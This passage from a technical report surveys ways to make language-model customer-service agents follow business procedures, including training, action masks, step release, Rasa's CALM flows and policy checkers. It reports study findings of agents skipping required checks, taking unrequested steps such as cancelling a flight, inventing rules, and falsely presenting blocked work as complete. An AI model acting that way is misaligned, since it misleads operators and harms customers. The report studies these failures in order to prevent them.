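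| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios passed, related procedures | 7 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Scenarios passed, held-out family | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Required tools called, held-out family | 45 of 63 | 60 of 63 |
| Correct outcome recorded, held-out family | 11 of 21 | 18 of 21 |

Before training, the model passed at least 97% of the checks that depended on the conversation, such as correctly relaying what the customer had said. Its failures were mostly in steps the procedure required, such as calling a tool or recording the right outcome. Training therefore mainly improved how well the model followed the procedure, and much of that improvement carried over to the new family.

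An untrained Qwen model three times as large, with 27 billion parameters, passed 37 of the 43 scenarios, compared with 40 for the trained small model. An operator with better hardware might therefore skip the training. The study held out only one family and used text conversations with simulated customers. It also didn't compare different training designs, so it's unknown how much the shuffling contributed.

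The same document produced the instructions, the training conversations and the tests, so a mistake in it could affect all of them without lowering the score. The researchers looked for such mistakes and found 11, three of which their tests had missed. One of those three recorded a call as successful when the customer was silent. Another mistake, which the tests caught, disclosed the balance to an unverified person in about 1% of the generated conversations. Thai law prohibits this, but the model could have learned it as correct behaviour.

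### Training with a critic

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled individual actions, because the outcome of a conversation doesn't show which step went wrong. They had Qwen3-32B attempt 500 of τ-bench's shop tasks five times each. A group of models judged whether each action invented information, broke a rule or used the wrong tool, and explained why. The researchers trained a critic on these explanations, used it to guide new attempts, and trained the final agent on the successful ones.

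On the shop's test tasks, training with the critic raised Qwen3-8B's pass^1 from 14.1% to 30.0% and its pass^4 from 5.2% to 14.8%. Training on successful conversations without the critic gave 27.6% and 12.2%, so the critiques added only 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

The gains didn't transfer reliably from the shop to the airline. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved in the shop, but its pass^4 on the airline's tasks fell from 24% to 12%. Qwen3-8B's pass^4 on those tasks fell from 8% to 6%, but reached 12% when the critic also checked the model's actions during the conversation. Training on another company's conversations could therefore make an airline's agent worse.

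### Choosing between a prompt and training

Prompts are much quicker to change than trained models. If the airline extends its refund window from 24 to 48 hours, someone can edit the rule in minutes, and the next conversation will use it. A model trained on the 24-hour limit may keep refusing refunds at 30 hours. Correcting it would take new examples, another training run and new tests. The training run may be the least work, since the debt-collection team also had to build the procedures, the simulator and the tests.

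Training is easier to justify when it teaches a skill and leaves the rules in the prompt, as Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues did. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* describes the alternative of training the policy documents into the model's weights. This shortens the prompt, but developers must then update the model whenever a policy changes. The debt-collection study didn't test revised versions of procedures the model had trained on, where the earlier training is most likely to interfere.

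Operators may also find that a newer model does better without any special training. Chen and colleagues' results on τ²-bench allow a direct comparison:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with corrected attempts | 56.0% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.5% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with corrected attempts | 82.0% | 88.6% | 96.5% |
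| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 91.2% | 97.4% |

Without special training, Qwen3.5-9B beat the trained version of its predecessor in all three settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4 by 17 to 48 percentage points. Training still helped Qwen3.5-9B, bringing this small model close to Sonnet 4.6. Training therefore makes the most sense for operators that must use a small model because of cost, speed or privacy. Others may do better to improve the prompt and wait for newer models.

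Newer models still break rules, however. Claude Sonnet 5 failed Eliav's 80-rule test like the rest, and even the best models broke rules in more than a fifth of their runs in Sadon and colleagues' deliberately difficult tests. Training doesn't eliminate violations either. When Yu left the policy checker running after training, it still intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%, and Yu recommends keeping it.

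## Limiting the steps the model can choose from

Yu's policy checker still had to block forbidden tool calls after training, because a trained model still has some chance of choosing any available step. An operator can instead use ordinary code to remove the forbidden steps first, so that the model picks the best of those that remain.

### Letting a hand-written program nominate the steps

Developers of telephone systems had this idea long before language models. In 2008 Williams, at AT&T's research laboratory, described the problem in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*. In research tests, learned dialogue policies had coped better with speech-recognition errors than hand-written ones, but their training could try any action at any time. Commercial systems have to guarantee certain rules, such as never printing a ticket before asking where the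 caller is leaving from. A developer could penalise the wrong order in the reward, but Williams objected that a penalty expresses a preference rather than the constraint the operator needs.

Williams's remedy was to run two programs side by side. A conventional hand-written controller keeps its own record of the conversation, but instead of naming one next action it nominates a set of allowed ones. The learned program is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which keeps a probability for each thing the caller might want because it can't be sure it heard correctly. From training it also has a value function, Q, which estimates the total reward that will follow from an action. The system takes the nominated action with the highest value:

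m* = argmax Q(x, aₘ), for m = 1, …, M

Here a₁ to a_M are the nominated actions, and x is a short list of facts about the conversation, drawn from both programs. The system considers only the actions that the controller has nominated, however much reward another action might bring. Under Williams's method, a policy could not learn to skip the airline's identity check to save points.

Williams built the method into a dialler that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees. On the first turn, the controller allowed only one action, asking for a name. Once the dialler had recognised a name, it could ask again or confirm. It could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and for the type of phone only if the person had both an office and a mobile number. It could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the name. The caller did not have to say "yes", so the learned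 policy still determined when there was enough evidence to transfer the call.

The reward was −1 for each action, +20 for a correct transfer and −20 for a wrong one. Williams compared three diallers in simulation: the laboratory's existing hand-written one, a POMDP that could take any action at any turn, and the combination of the two. With enough training calls, the POMDP and the combination both completed more calls than the hand-written dialler and performed about equally well. The combination needed far fewer training calls to do so, and its results varied less when Williams repeated the training ten times.

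The constraint made training faster and guaranteed that the dialler would never transfer a call without trying to confirm the name, but it didn't make the fully trained dialler better at connecting calls. Williams tested the diallers on the same simulated callers used to train them, a practice Paek criticised, so their lead over the hand-written dialler may be smaller with real callers. The laboratory installed one trained version on its internal phone system, but the paper has no results from those calls.

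The method also suited the way designers already worked. They were used to writing programs that output one action per turn, and Williams (2010) pointed out in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that it is fairly easy to change such a program to output several actions. A bank that already made callers verify a password before transferring funds could keep that rule in code and use training for the remaining decisions.

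### Action masks

In 2017 Williams, Asadi and Zweig, in *Hybrid Code Networks*, used the same idea with a neural network that gives every action on a fixed list a probability. The developer's code supplies an action mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per action. The program multiplies each probability by its entry and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(a) = m(a)p(a) / Σ m(b)p(b)

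In this formula, p(a) is the network's probability for action a, m(a) is 1 if the code permits the action and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over every action b on the list. Suppose a customer with an ineligible booking has pushed the airline's chatbot towards paying, so that it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a refund, 0.3 to a refusal and 0.2 to a transfer to staff. Masking the refund sets its probability to exactly zero, however hard the customer pushes. The probability of a refusal rises to 0.6 and that of a transfer to 0.4.

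On simulated restaurant bookings, the mask greatly reduced the number of example dialogues the network needed, although the network eventually reached 100% accuracy without it. On dialogues with real people, the mask slightly lowered accuracy, from 54.0% to 53.1% of turns in one version of the network and from 55.6% to 52.7% in another. These scores measure how often the network reproduced an earlier system's reply, so they don't show whether the mask prevented harmful steps.

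Williams and colleagues also trained the network for two of Microsoft's customer-support services, one for forgotten passwords and one for locked accounts. A mask is useful only where the operator has rules about what must come first, and in these services any question could reasonably follow any other, so they wrote no mask for either. The network still outperformed the existing rule-based system after about 30 example dialogues.

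Tannenbaum (2026), in *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, applies the idea to a language-model sales agent for websites. At each turn the agent can answer, ask for clarification, propose a next step or hand off to a person, and code works out which of these are open to it:

Aₜ = Allowed(sₜ, Kₜ, P)

The inputs are the record of the conversation (sₜ), current business facts such as prices and availability (Kₜ), and the company's policy (P). Tannenbaum presents the design as a specification and has not tested it. The design is also meant to exclude unsupported promises, but limiting the kinds of action can't do that alone, because an agent allowed to answer questions can put an unsupported promise in an answer.

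A language model writes a tool call token by token, so a mask on the model itself has to work on tokens. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a travel-booking agent whose written procedure requires a distance check before any booking. Until the agent has checked the distance for a route, the software gives zero probability to any token that could lead only to a forbidden tool's name, so the agent can't write a call to either booking tool. The software also raises the probability of tools that move the task forward, because agents that are only blocked tend to keep trying the same call.

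Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task. In four test settings, including two adapted from τ²-bench, Llama 3.1 did so on roughly 5–20% of tasks without the software and 30–60% with it. Stronger models generally did better when the software explained why it had refused a call and suggested another.

The software masks each input to a tool separately, so it can still let through a forbidden combination of permitted inputs. A further check has to examine the finished call. Masking tokens also requires access to the model's token probabilities, and Anand and colleagues used masking only on open-weight models. An operator that rents a commercial model can get a similar effect by leaving forbidden tools out of the list it sends with each request.

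### A mask for the airline's refunds

To apply a mask to its refund procedure, the airline needs a record with a field for every fact its four rules depend on. The table uses the example of the customer whose Lisbon flight the airline cancelled. The model can always answer general questions or transfer the customer to staff, so the last column lists only the other steps the mask allows.

| Point in the conversation | What the record shows | Steps the mask adds |
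|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | Nothing verified | Ask for the booking reference and one-time code |
| The customer sends both | Reference and code received | Verify the customer |
| Verification succeeds | Identity verified | Look up the booking |
| The booking shows that the airline cancelled | Refund of $240 due, not confirmed | State the amount and ask for confirmation |
| The customer says yes | Amount confirmed | Pay the refund |
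| The payment goes through | Refund paid | Tell the customer that the airline has paid |

The customer who yesterday cancelled a ticket bought three weeks earlier gets the same steps until the chatbot looks up the booking. The record then shows that no refund is due, so the mask lets the chatbot refuse the refund instead of asking for confirmation. The refund tool stays unavailable even if the customer insists. Either customer can still stop halfway to ask about baggage and then carry on. A strict sequence of states would allow this only if a programmer had planned for it.

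The record also has to tie each fact to a particular ticket. Anand and colleagues' software tracks every route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't unlock a booking from Toronto to Montreal. If the airline's record didn't keep tickets separate, a mother's cancelled flight could unlock a refund for her son, who cancelled his own ticket.

Tool results can fill most of the fields, but no tool reports whether the customer agreed to the amount. Software has to infer that from the customer's message, and a reply like "yes, but I meant the Porto flight" is easy to misread.

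### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tests a related method in which a server hides the later steps of a procedure from the model. The server sends one instruction and waits for the model to carry it out and report the result in a fixed format before sending the next. This leaves a log of every step for an auditor to read.

Schabert and Peters compared step release with putting the same procedure in the system prompt, using four open-weight models that ranged from the small Ministral 3 8B to the much more capable Kimi K2.5. They ran 15,475 trials with simulated tools in 13 domains of SOP-Bench, a benchmark built from business procedures written by human experts. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods, sorting customer complaints and vetting business clients. Their main results exclude one domain because its procedure branches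 too widely for their measure of adherence.

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, Ministral used an average of 20 distinct sequences of tool calls per domain, and 44 when classifying videos. Kimi averaged 6.6. Some of this variety is legitimate because different cases need different steps, but it makes the model's next step hard for a supervisor to predict.

In the domain for vetting business clients, each model also skipped the procedure in between 31% and 49% of the cases it got right. Kimi got 71 of the 90 cases right but skipped the checks in 34 of those. An operator that has to show a regulator that it vetted its clients would have to count those 34 as failures. With step release, Kimi got only 54 cases right, but it followed the procedure in all 54. Before, it had done both in only 37 cases.

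The table gives the results for all 12 domains. The last column counts every correct answer, including those that skipped the procedure.

| Model | Adherence, full prompt | Adherence, step release | Correct and adherent, full prompt | Correct and adherent, step release | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
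| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model. Ministral's share of answers that were both correct and adherent rose by 6.5 percentage points, mostly because it followed the procedure where it had previously taken a shortcut. Its gain in total correct answers was small enough to be due to chance. The three more capable models, which could already work out the procedure from the prompt, lost some accuracy.

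Step release also made the capable models more predictable. On dangerous goods, GLM 5 went from using six different sequences of tool calls to using one. Ministral followed the procedure more often but used more distinct sequences than before, so a small model may still be hard to predict.

The effect of step release on correct, adherent answers depended heavily on the procedure. Averaged over the four models, the share of these answers rose by 39.8 points in detecting spoofed traffic, where models had often ignored the procedure. It fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos, where the procedure branches and the models had benefited from reading ahead. Step release also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took more than twice as long, partly because the server sent the conversation so far again at each step. Kimi's average time per task rose from 37 to 81 seconds, which could be acceptable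 for vetting a client overnight but not for a customer waiting in a chat.

### How much came from clearer wording

Schabert and Peters rewrote all the procedures before comparing the two methods. They used the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY as internet standards define them, to separate requirements from recommendations. In a separate test that kept the whole procedure in the prompt, this rewriting raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 61% to 83%.

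The keywords alone made almost no difference in early trials. The successful version also named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and explained what to do in unusual cases. But the clearer text made it easier for the model to infer an answer without calling the tools. The share of correct answers the model reached by skipping the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

If only adherent runs count, rewriting the procedure raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 60.6% to 78.4%. Adding step release left accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.8%, and mainly removed the shortcuts. An operator with a vague procedure should therefore rewrite it first, which also avoids the extra cost that step release adds to each run.

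### What counted as following the procedure

Schabert and Peters counted a run as adherent if the model called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. Suppose the airline's procedure uses three tools, one to verify the customer, one to fetch the booking and one to pay the refund. A chatbot that skipped verification but called the other two would still count as adherent.

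When the researchers required every expected tool, step release lowered adherence for the two most capable models instead of raising it, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. This stricter measure is uncertain too, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each case needs and the researchers had to infer some of them. Ministral skipped fewer procedures with step release under every definition they tried, but for the capable models the result depended on the definition.

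The study also can't isolate the effect of hiding later steps, because step release gave the models shorter instructions and extra guidance at each step too. Before testing, the researchers had used logs from step release on the same tasks to find and correct mistakes in some procedures, which may have favoured step release.

Step release also leaves shortcuts possible, because the server moves on when the model reports that it has finished. In the client-vetting domain, Ministral still skipped the procedure in 3 of its 39 correct answers. For a step as important as the airline's identity check, the server should look for the tool's result instead of relying on the model's report.

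### Choosing the next step from tool results

Schabert and Peters suggest that a server could handle branching procedures better by choosing the next step based on the results of the last one. Balaji and colleagues had already tested such a design in 703 conversations with simulated customers. Their code stores the procedure as a graph and gives the model the instructions and tools for one task at a time. After each tool result, the code checks a condition, such as whether a loan applicant's risk level is acceptable, and selects the next task. CALM, a design from Rasa's developers, also leaves the order of steps to code.

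Balaji and colleagues gave a conversation a score of zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, the score was the share of tool inputs that were correct. GPT-4o averaged 0.717 with this design and 0.564 with the whole procedure in its prompt. The smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 0.649 with the design, higher than GPT-4o without it.

Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from conversations in which something went wrong. When the customer had every detail and all the tools worked, it scored 0.87 with or without the design. The design raised its score from 0.51 to 0.86 when a tool failed, and from 0.31 to 0.53 when the customer was missing a detail. Agents given the full procedure in the prompt often continued despite these problems, whereas agents given one task at a time stopped. An operator that tested only conversations without such problems could easily conclude that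 the extra code didn't help.

The models still made up some tool inputs. In one example, a customer gave a credit score of 720 and the agent submitted 700, the sample value in the tool's description. The step was permitted and came at the right time, but a loan decision could depend on those 20 points. Balaji's company, Observe.AI, uses the design for more than 6,000 calls a day, but the paper gives no error rate for them.

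### What a mask cannot correct

A mask enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If a programmer at the airline typed 48 hours instead of 24, the chatbot would offer refunds to everyone who cancelled on the second day, and even a model that had been trained on the correct policy could do little to prevent this.

Schabert and Peters found a similar problem in a warehouse domain that they excluded from the main study. Its barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 41% of cases. With step release, DeepSeek V3.2 followed the procedure, used the tool's results and got 45% of the cases right. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it ignored the tool, read the barcode result from the case data and got 57% right. The shortcut worked better here because the tool was faulty.

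Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) showed in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that a mask is also only as accurate as the record it relies on. They gave agents projects with steps to carry out on request, in a required order and normally only once. An episode succeeded only if the agent made no mistakes. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes with only the conversation to go on, and in 55% when it also had an accurate checklist. Telling it each turn what the record implied raised this to 84%, and having software also refuse forbidden steps raised it to 98%. The differences were smaller when the model could reason first.

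The researchers then introduced random errors into the software's record. Success fell from 98% to 72% with about one error per episode, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with six or seven. In another test, they reworded the users' requests. This caused the software to match some requests to the wrong step, and success fell from 100% to 78%. At the airline, an error that marked a stranger as verified could let that person get a refund. The opposite error would stop a genuine customer from proceeding, even if the model understood the request perfectly.

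The model may also take a permitted step that nobody asked for. When Zhang and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.6-35B for a step that wasn't available yet, it sometimes carried out the missing earlier steps and then the requested one. The software allowed every call because the steps were in the correct order. If a customer asked only whether a booking was refundable, an airline chatbot could cancel the flight to make it eligible for a refund. Refusing any step that didn't match the current request raised success from 88% to 96%, but this requires the software to understand the request.

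The software made less difference on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It blocked every change that broke its rules, but the agent still made wrongful changes in 35% of episodes, down from 54%. Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes, did no better with the software than without it.

Finally, a mask on tool calls does not restrict what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can still invent rules, such as the one about cancelling two days before departure. Blocking a step can even lead to a false statement. When Zhang and colleagues' software blocked a step without notifying the model until the next turn, Qwen3.6-35B presented the work as complete in 70 of 86 cases. Notifying the model in the same turn eliminated the problem. The debt-collection agent avoids most false statements because it can only choose sentences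 from an approved list, but a customer with an unexpected question gets the closest prewritten answer.

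## Flows written in code, with the model as interpreter

A mask narrows the model's choices but still lets it pick the next step. In a stricter design, the model only translates the customer's message into short commands, and ordinary code decides what happens next. Rasa, the company that makes the toolkit of the same name, adopted this design after several years of splitting that decision between a learned policy and hand-written rules.

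### Stories and rules

In the 2017 version of Rasa, a learned policy chose every action, based on the example dialogues that Rasa calls stories. By 2020 developers could also write rules. For the invented airline, a slightly simplified story might look like this:

```
story: refund for a flight the airline cancelled
steps:
- intent: request_refund
- action: ask_reference_and_code
- intent: give_reference_and_code
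- action: verify_customer
- action: look_up_booking
- slot: cancelled_by = airline
- action: ask_confirmation
- intent: affirm
- action: pay_refund
```

The intents are the customer's moves and the actions are the chatbot's. A slot is a field in the chatbot's record of the conversation. Rules use the same format but are much shorter:

```
rule: admit to being a chatbot
steps:
- intent: ask_if_bot
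- action: say_chatbot
```

This rule applies whenever a customer asks the question, whatever was said before. According to the *Rules* page of Rasa's documentation, rules can't generalise to conversation paths they don't cover. By training on stories, the learned policy can predict what to do on paths that no story contains.

Rasa's *Policies* explains how the chatbot chooses its next action. Three policies each propose an action with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the chatbot takes the action with the highest confidence. The first policy follows the rules. The second looks for a memorised story that matches the last few turns and, if it finds one, proposes that story's next action with a confidence of 1. The third is the learned policy. In a tie, rules take priority over memorised stories, and both take priority over the learned policy. In practice, the learned policy usually decides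 the action only when no rule or memorised story fits.

In a demonstration by Rasa (2020), a small chatbot asked how the user was, and the user replied "no". None of the chatbot's three stories covered that reply, so the learned policy guessed, with very low confidence, that it should greet the user again. By default, the software replaces guesses below 0.3 confidence with a fallback, such as asking the user to rephrase. This does not catch mistakes the policy makes with higher confidence.

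The airline couldn't avoid the problem by writing its refund procedure as one long rule, because by default a rule covers only a single customer message. Rasa set this limit to stop developers from building state machines too large to maintain. Longer exchanges therefore depended on stories, including exchanges in which the customer changed the subject. In an example from Rasa's *Writing Conversation Data*, a customer who is paying a credit card bill asks for their balance, which a rule can handle because it takes one reply. If the customer asks to make a transfer instead, the developer has to write another story showing how to switch tasks and return. With ten tasks there are 90 possible switches, although the learned policy might generalise to some that the developer left out.

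Many developers worked this way. Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues counted 5,271 distinct Rasa chatbots on GitHub in *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots* (2025). Rasa now labels the framework "legacy".

### How CALM handles a message

Its successor, CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), doesn't use a learned policy to choose the chatbot's actions. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, describe four steps that follow each message:

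1. A language model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into commands, usually one to three of them.
2. Code checks the commands and updates the record.
3. If the customer has left the expected path, for instance by correcting an earlier answer, code adds a ready-made repair pattern.
4. Code carries out the business procedure until it needs something else from the customer.

The procedure is a flow, which a developer writes in advance. The airline's might look like this in simplified form:

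```
refund_booking:
  description: refund a cancelled flight
  steps:
  - collect: booking_reference
  - collect: one_time_code
  - action: verify_customer
  - if not verified: end
  - action: look_up_booking
  - if no refund due: refuse and end
  - collect: refund_confirmed
  - if not confirmed: end
  - action: pay_refund
```

Unlike a story, the flow does not describe how the customer will behave. "Collect" means only that the chatbot needs a detail, which the customer may give when asked or may already have mentioned.

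The model can choose from seven commands: start a flow, cancel one, fill a slot, make small talk, request an answer from the company's documents, hand over to a person, or ask which of several flows the customer means. It sees the whole conversation, so it can interpret replies that an intent classifier would probably get wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot asks whether a passenger is travelling in economy class, the passenger answers "sadly", and the model sets the economy slot to true. In another, a bank customer types only "card". The model asks whether they want to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it, and then correctly takes the reply "cancel" as a request to cancel the card, not the conversation.

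Code keeps the active flows in a stack, with the newest on top, and runs the top one. When a customer interrupts a refund with a question, the code puts a flow for answering it on top of the refund flow, and the refund resumes once the chatbot has answered. The model's commands can add flows and fill slots but can't edit a flow or delete it from the stack directly. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that this makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic by giving the model instructions.

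That is right about the order of steps, but a customer can still influence what goes into the slots. The airline's flow therefore has to take facts from the booking system, such as who cancelled the flight.

### A customer who changes their mind

Suppose the customer with the cancelled Lisbon flight asks for a refund, mistypes the booking reference, and finally decides to take a later flight.

| What the customer does | Commands from the model | What the code does |
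|---|---|---|
| Asks for a refund | Start refund_booking | Asks for the booking reference |
| Types a reference | Set booking_reference | Asks for the one-time code |
| Corrects the reference and gives the code | Set booking_reference; set one_time_code | Updates the reference, verifies the customer, fetches the booking, states the amount of $240 and asks for confirmation |
| Asks how long refunds take | Answer from the company's documents | Answers, then asks for confirmation again |
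| Decides to take a later flight instead | Cancel refund_booking; start rebook_flight | Ends the refund and begins the rebooking |

The code never reaches the payment step. The airline also didn't have to write a path for this conversation, because Rasa supplies patterns for corrections, interruptions and cancellations that work with every flow. Developers can change these patterns, for example to make the chatbot confirm a correction before accepting it.

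Here the customer corrected the reference before the lookup. If the customer had changed it after hearing the amount, the flow would have had to fetch the new booking and check its eligibility before asking again.

The airline could also put a guard on the rebooking flow so that it starts only for verified customers. According to Rasa's *Starting Flows*, a guarded flow can still start in three cases: when another flow calls it, when another flow links to it, or when a special message triggers an intent assigned to it. An identity check that must never be skipped therefore also belongs inside the flow or the payment software.

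### The comparison with intent-based chatbots

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same chatbot twice, once with CALM and once with an intent-based design in Rasa. The chatbot was for an imaginary bank account with travel rewards, and its tasks included transferring money, replacing cards and searching for hotels. GPT-4 produced the commands for the CALM version.

They tested both chatbots on 71 scripted conversations, which averaged 7.8 turns and included corrections and changes of subject. The CALM chatbot passed 68 (95.8%) and the intent-based one passed 34 (47.9%). The two did almost equally well on the largest group of tests, where CALM passed all 24 and the intent-based chatbot passed 22. On the other 47, CALM passed 44 and the intent-based chatbot only 12. CALM also needed fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 compared with 1,713.

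All four authors worked at Rasa, and they used the test conversations as a guide while building both chatbots. The intent-based version's score also depends on how much work they put into it, since they could have kept adding cases by hand. They say the two versions took similar effort and caution against relying too heavily on the numbers. The result is good evidence that general repair patterns save work. It is weaker evidence of how the chatbots would perform with real customers, because the tests varied what users did but not how they phrased it, and misunderstanding a user's phrasing is the main way the model can fail in this design.

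The small scale is another limitation. When an operator has too many flows to describe to the model at once, CALM first selects the most likely ones by comparing their descriptions with the customer's message. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among the top 20. But their bank chatbot had only 14 flows, so if they measured this on that chatbot, the top 20 would always have included every flow.

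### Procedures in prose

Zeng and Yan (2025) think flows like these are too difficult for customer-service staff who can't program. Their paper, *ADL*, presents a language for describing chatbots in which developers can write most of the procedure in plain English. The language is declarative, meaning the developer describes what each part of the chatbot should do and leaves much of the execution to the software. One kind of agent answers questions from documents, another follows prose instructions, a third runs a fixed flow, and a fourth decides which of the others should respond.

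Several tasks from one of Rasa's banking demonstrations have been rewritten in ADL. To build the task of removing a payee in CALM, a developer defines the flow, slots, replies and action separately. In ADL, one sentence of instructions replaces the flow and the replies, and the model works out the conversation.

Their card-blocking example shows how such a rewrite can go wrong. In CALM, the flow marks the old card as inactive after arranging a replacement. The ADL instructions include this step if the customer declines a new card, but omit it if the customer accepts one and confirms their address. A model that followed them exactly could leave a stolen card active. A flow could contain the same omission, and the code would then repeat it every time.

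*NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes an Nvidia toolkit that mixes the two approaches in another way. The toolkit runs flows written in a language called Colang and can also have the model generate new flows.

### How commercial platforms mix the two

By 2026 several platforms let developers combine fixed flows with free generation, but they give the model freedom in different places.

Google lets developers use model-generated text in a fixed flow. According to Google Cloud, the developer places a "generator" in the flow, which stores the generated text under a name so that a later reply can include it. The developer's flow determines when the model generates text, but the text may still be wrong.

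On PolyAI's platform for telephone agents, the model can choose the branch. The developer describes each condition in words, such as "the caller has confirmed a booking for more than 15 guests", and the model decides whether it holds. In other steps, ordinary code chooses the branch, and PolyAI recommends asking for confirmation before any code step that changes the chatbot's record. The airline would want code to decide whether a refund is due, because the 24-hour limit requires no interpretation.

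In the earlier version of Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, the model made every decision during the conversation. Salesforce acknowledges that this design did not guarantee a set path through a procedure. In October 2025, it announced Agent Script, a language for writing the fixed parts in code while the model handles the rest (Winkelmeyer, 2025). Kharrat, who manages the product, describes six levels of control, ranging from the model choosing actions without written instructions to Agent Script determining the sequence.

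Rasa has moved in the opposite direction by adding "autonomous steps" to its flows. In an example from Rasa (2025), an agent negotiates an appointment, using whatever tools it needs, until it finds an acceptable time. The flow then resumes for the final confirmation. Rasa's *ReAct Sub Agents* lists the built-in version as a beta feature.

These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they don't include error rates. Microsoft's advice to keep payments and deletions in a fixed sequence follows the same approach.

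### Where the design breaks

If the model gives the wrong command, the code will run the wrong flow exactly as written. A customer who asks, "Could I get my money back if I cancelled tomorrow?" wants information, but the model might start the cancellation flow. The default prompts in Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* instruct the model to start a flow only when the request is clear, but also to prefer starting one when the choice between that and answering from documents is unclear. The prompt for GPT-5.2 adds an exception for questions about rules and policies, which would cover this customer's question.

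A confirmation step limits the damage. In Bocklisch and colleagues' money-transfer flow, the chatbot must ask for final confirmation even if the model has already filled the confirmation slot, so a "yes" earlier in the conversation can't approve the payment. The airline's refund flow needs the same setting.

The commands can't fully express some requests. The customer with the ill sister asked for a refund or, if that wasn't possible, a change of date. The commands can start both flows, but they can't specify that the date should change only if a refund isn't possible. By default, Rasa runs both flows in sequence when no other flow is active, so the chatbot could refund the ticket and then ask for a new travel date. Developers can instead have the chatbot ask the customer which task they want.

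The chatbot may be unable to help with a request that no flow covers. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to add a partner to a credit card, and the chatbot replies that it can't help. An optional component can have a language model reword this reply to mention the card, but the customer still gets no help. Bocklisch and colleagues also warn that rewording can change a reply's meaning. Rasa's default hand-off to a person likewise only sends a message that the chatbot can't help. The operator has to build the actual transfer, and California's new law will make that transfer a legal concern for large companies.

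Flows also take work to write and maintain. The demonstration bank's 14 flows took about 84 lines each, counting slots and replies. Each flow needs a description distinct from the others, since the model uses the descriptions to choose between them. Adding a "change booking" flow could cause mistakes in an existing "cancel booking" flow, even if no one has edited the existing flow.

### The case for freer agents

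Zeng and Yan argue that developers can't realistically code every possible interaction, and that chatbots with rigid flows "will fall apart" once users have more freedom. They expect language models to become good enough to follow business procedures written in prose. Their view gets some support from the bank whose referral chatbot did better after moving from fixed branches to a free loop, though that chatbot couldn't make payments.

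CALM answers part of this objection. Its flows list what the operator needs to know, and the repair patterns handle many of the ways a conversation can depart from the flow, so developers don't have to code each path. The objection remains strong for tasks that nobody anticipated.

Supporters of fixed flows reply that instructions written in prose can't guarantee the order of steps, as Shrivastava argues in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (2026). Salesforce adds that an agent should follow the same steps each time it handles a loan approval or patient triage, because someone may need to audit or reproduce the result. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is also criticising its own earlier design.

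The disagreement is mostly about what to start with, since ADL also has fixed flows and Rasa's flows can now include free agents. Zeng and Yan would start with prose and add a flow where a task needs one, while Rasa starts with a flow and adds an agent where a step needs one. Zeng and Yan leave open whether prose produces better chatbots and call for a benchmark to compare the two. The benchmark would have to count both the requests a chatbot couldn't handle and the required steps it skipped, because counting only one would favour one of the designs.

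## Checking actions and replies while the chatbot runs

An operator that gives a language model more freedom than a flow allows can still have other software check each step before it takes effect. This run-time check accepts or refuses a complete step that the model has proposed, such as paying $240 to a particular card, whereas an action mask applies before the model chooses. A run-time check can also examine the chatbot's replies, which nobody can list in advance.

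### What a check receives and what follows a refusal

A check on a tool call receives the tool's name and inputs, but most rules depend on other facts too. Before allowing a refund, the airline's check needs the booking record, which shows who cancelled the flight. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a check of this kind for τ²-bench. When the model proposes a call, the software reads the current database and a log of earlier events, then applies this test:

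allow = some permission holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition applies ∧ no error occurred

The symbol ∧ means "and". The last condition blocks the call if a fact is missing. For example, the airline's check would block the refund if the booking system failed to return the cancellation time.

Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and proved that the checking software applies them correctly. In tests with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the check and none with it. The proof covers only the rules as written, and the researchers wrote rules only for the parts of each company policy that software can enforce when an agent calls a tool.

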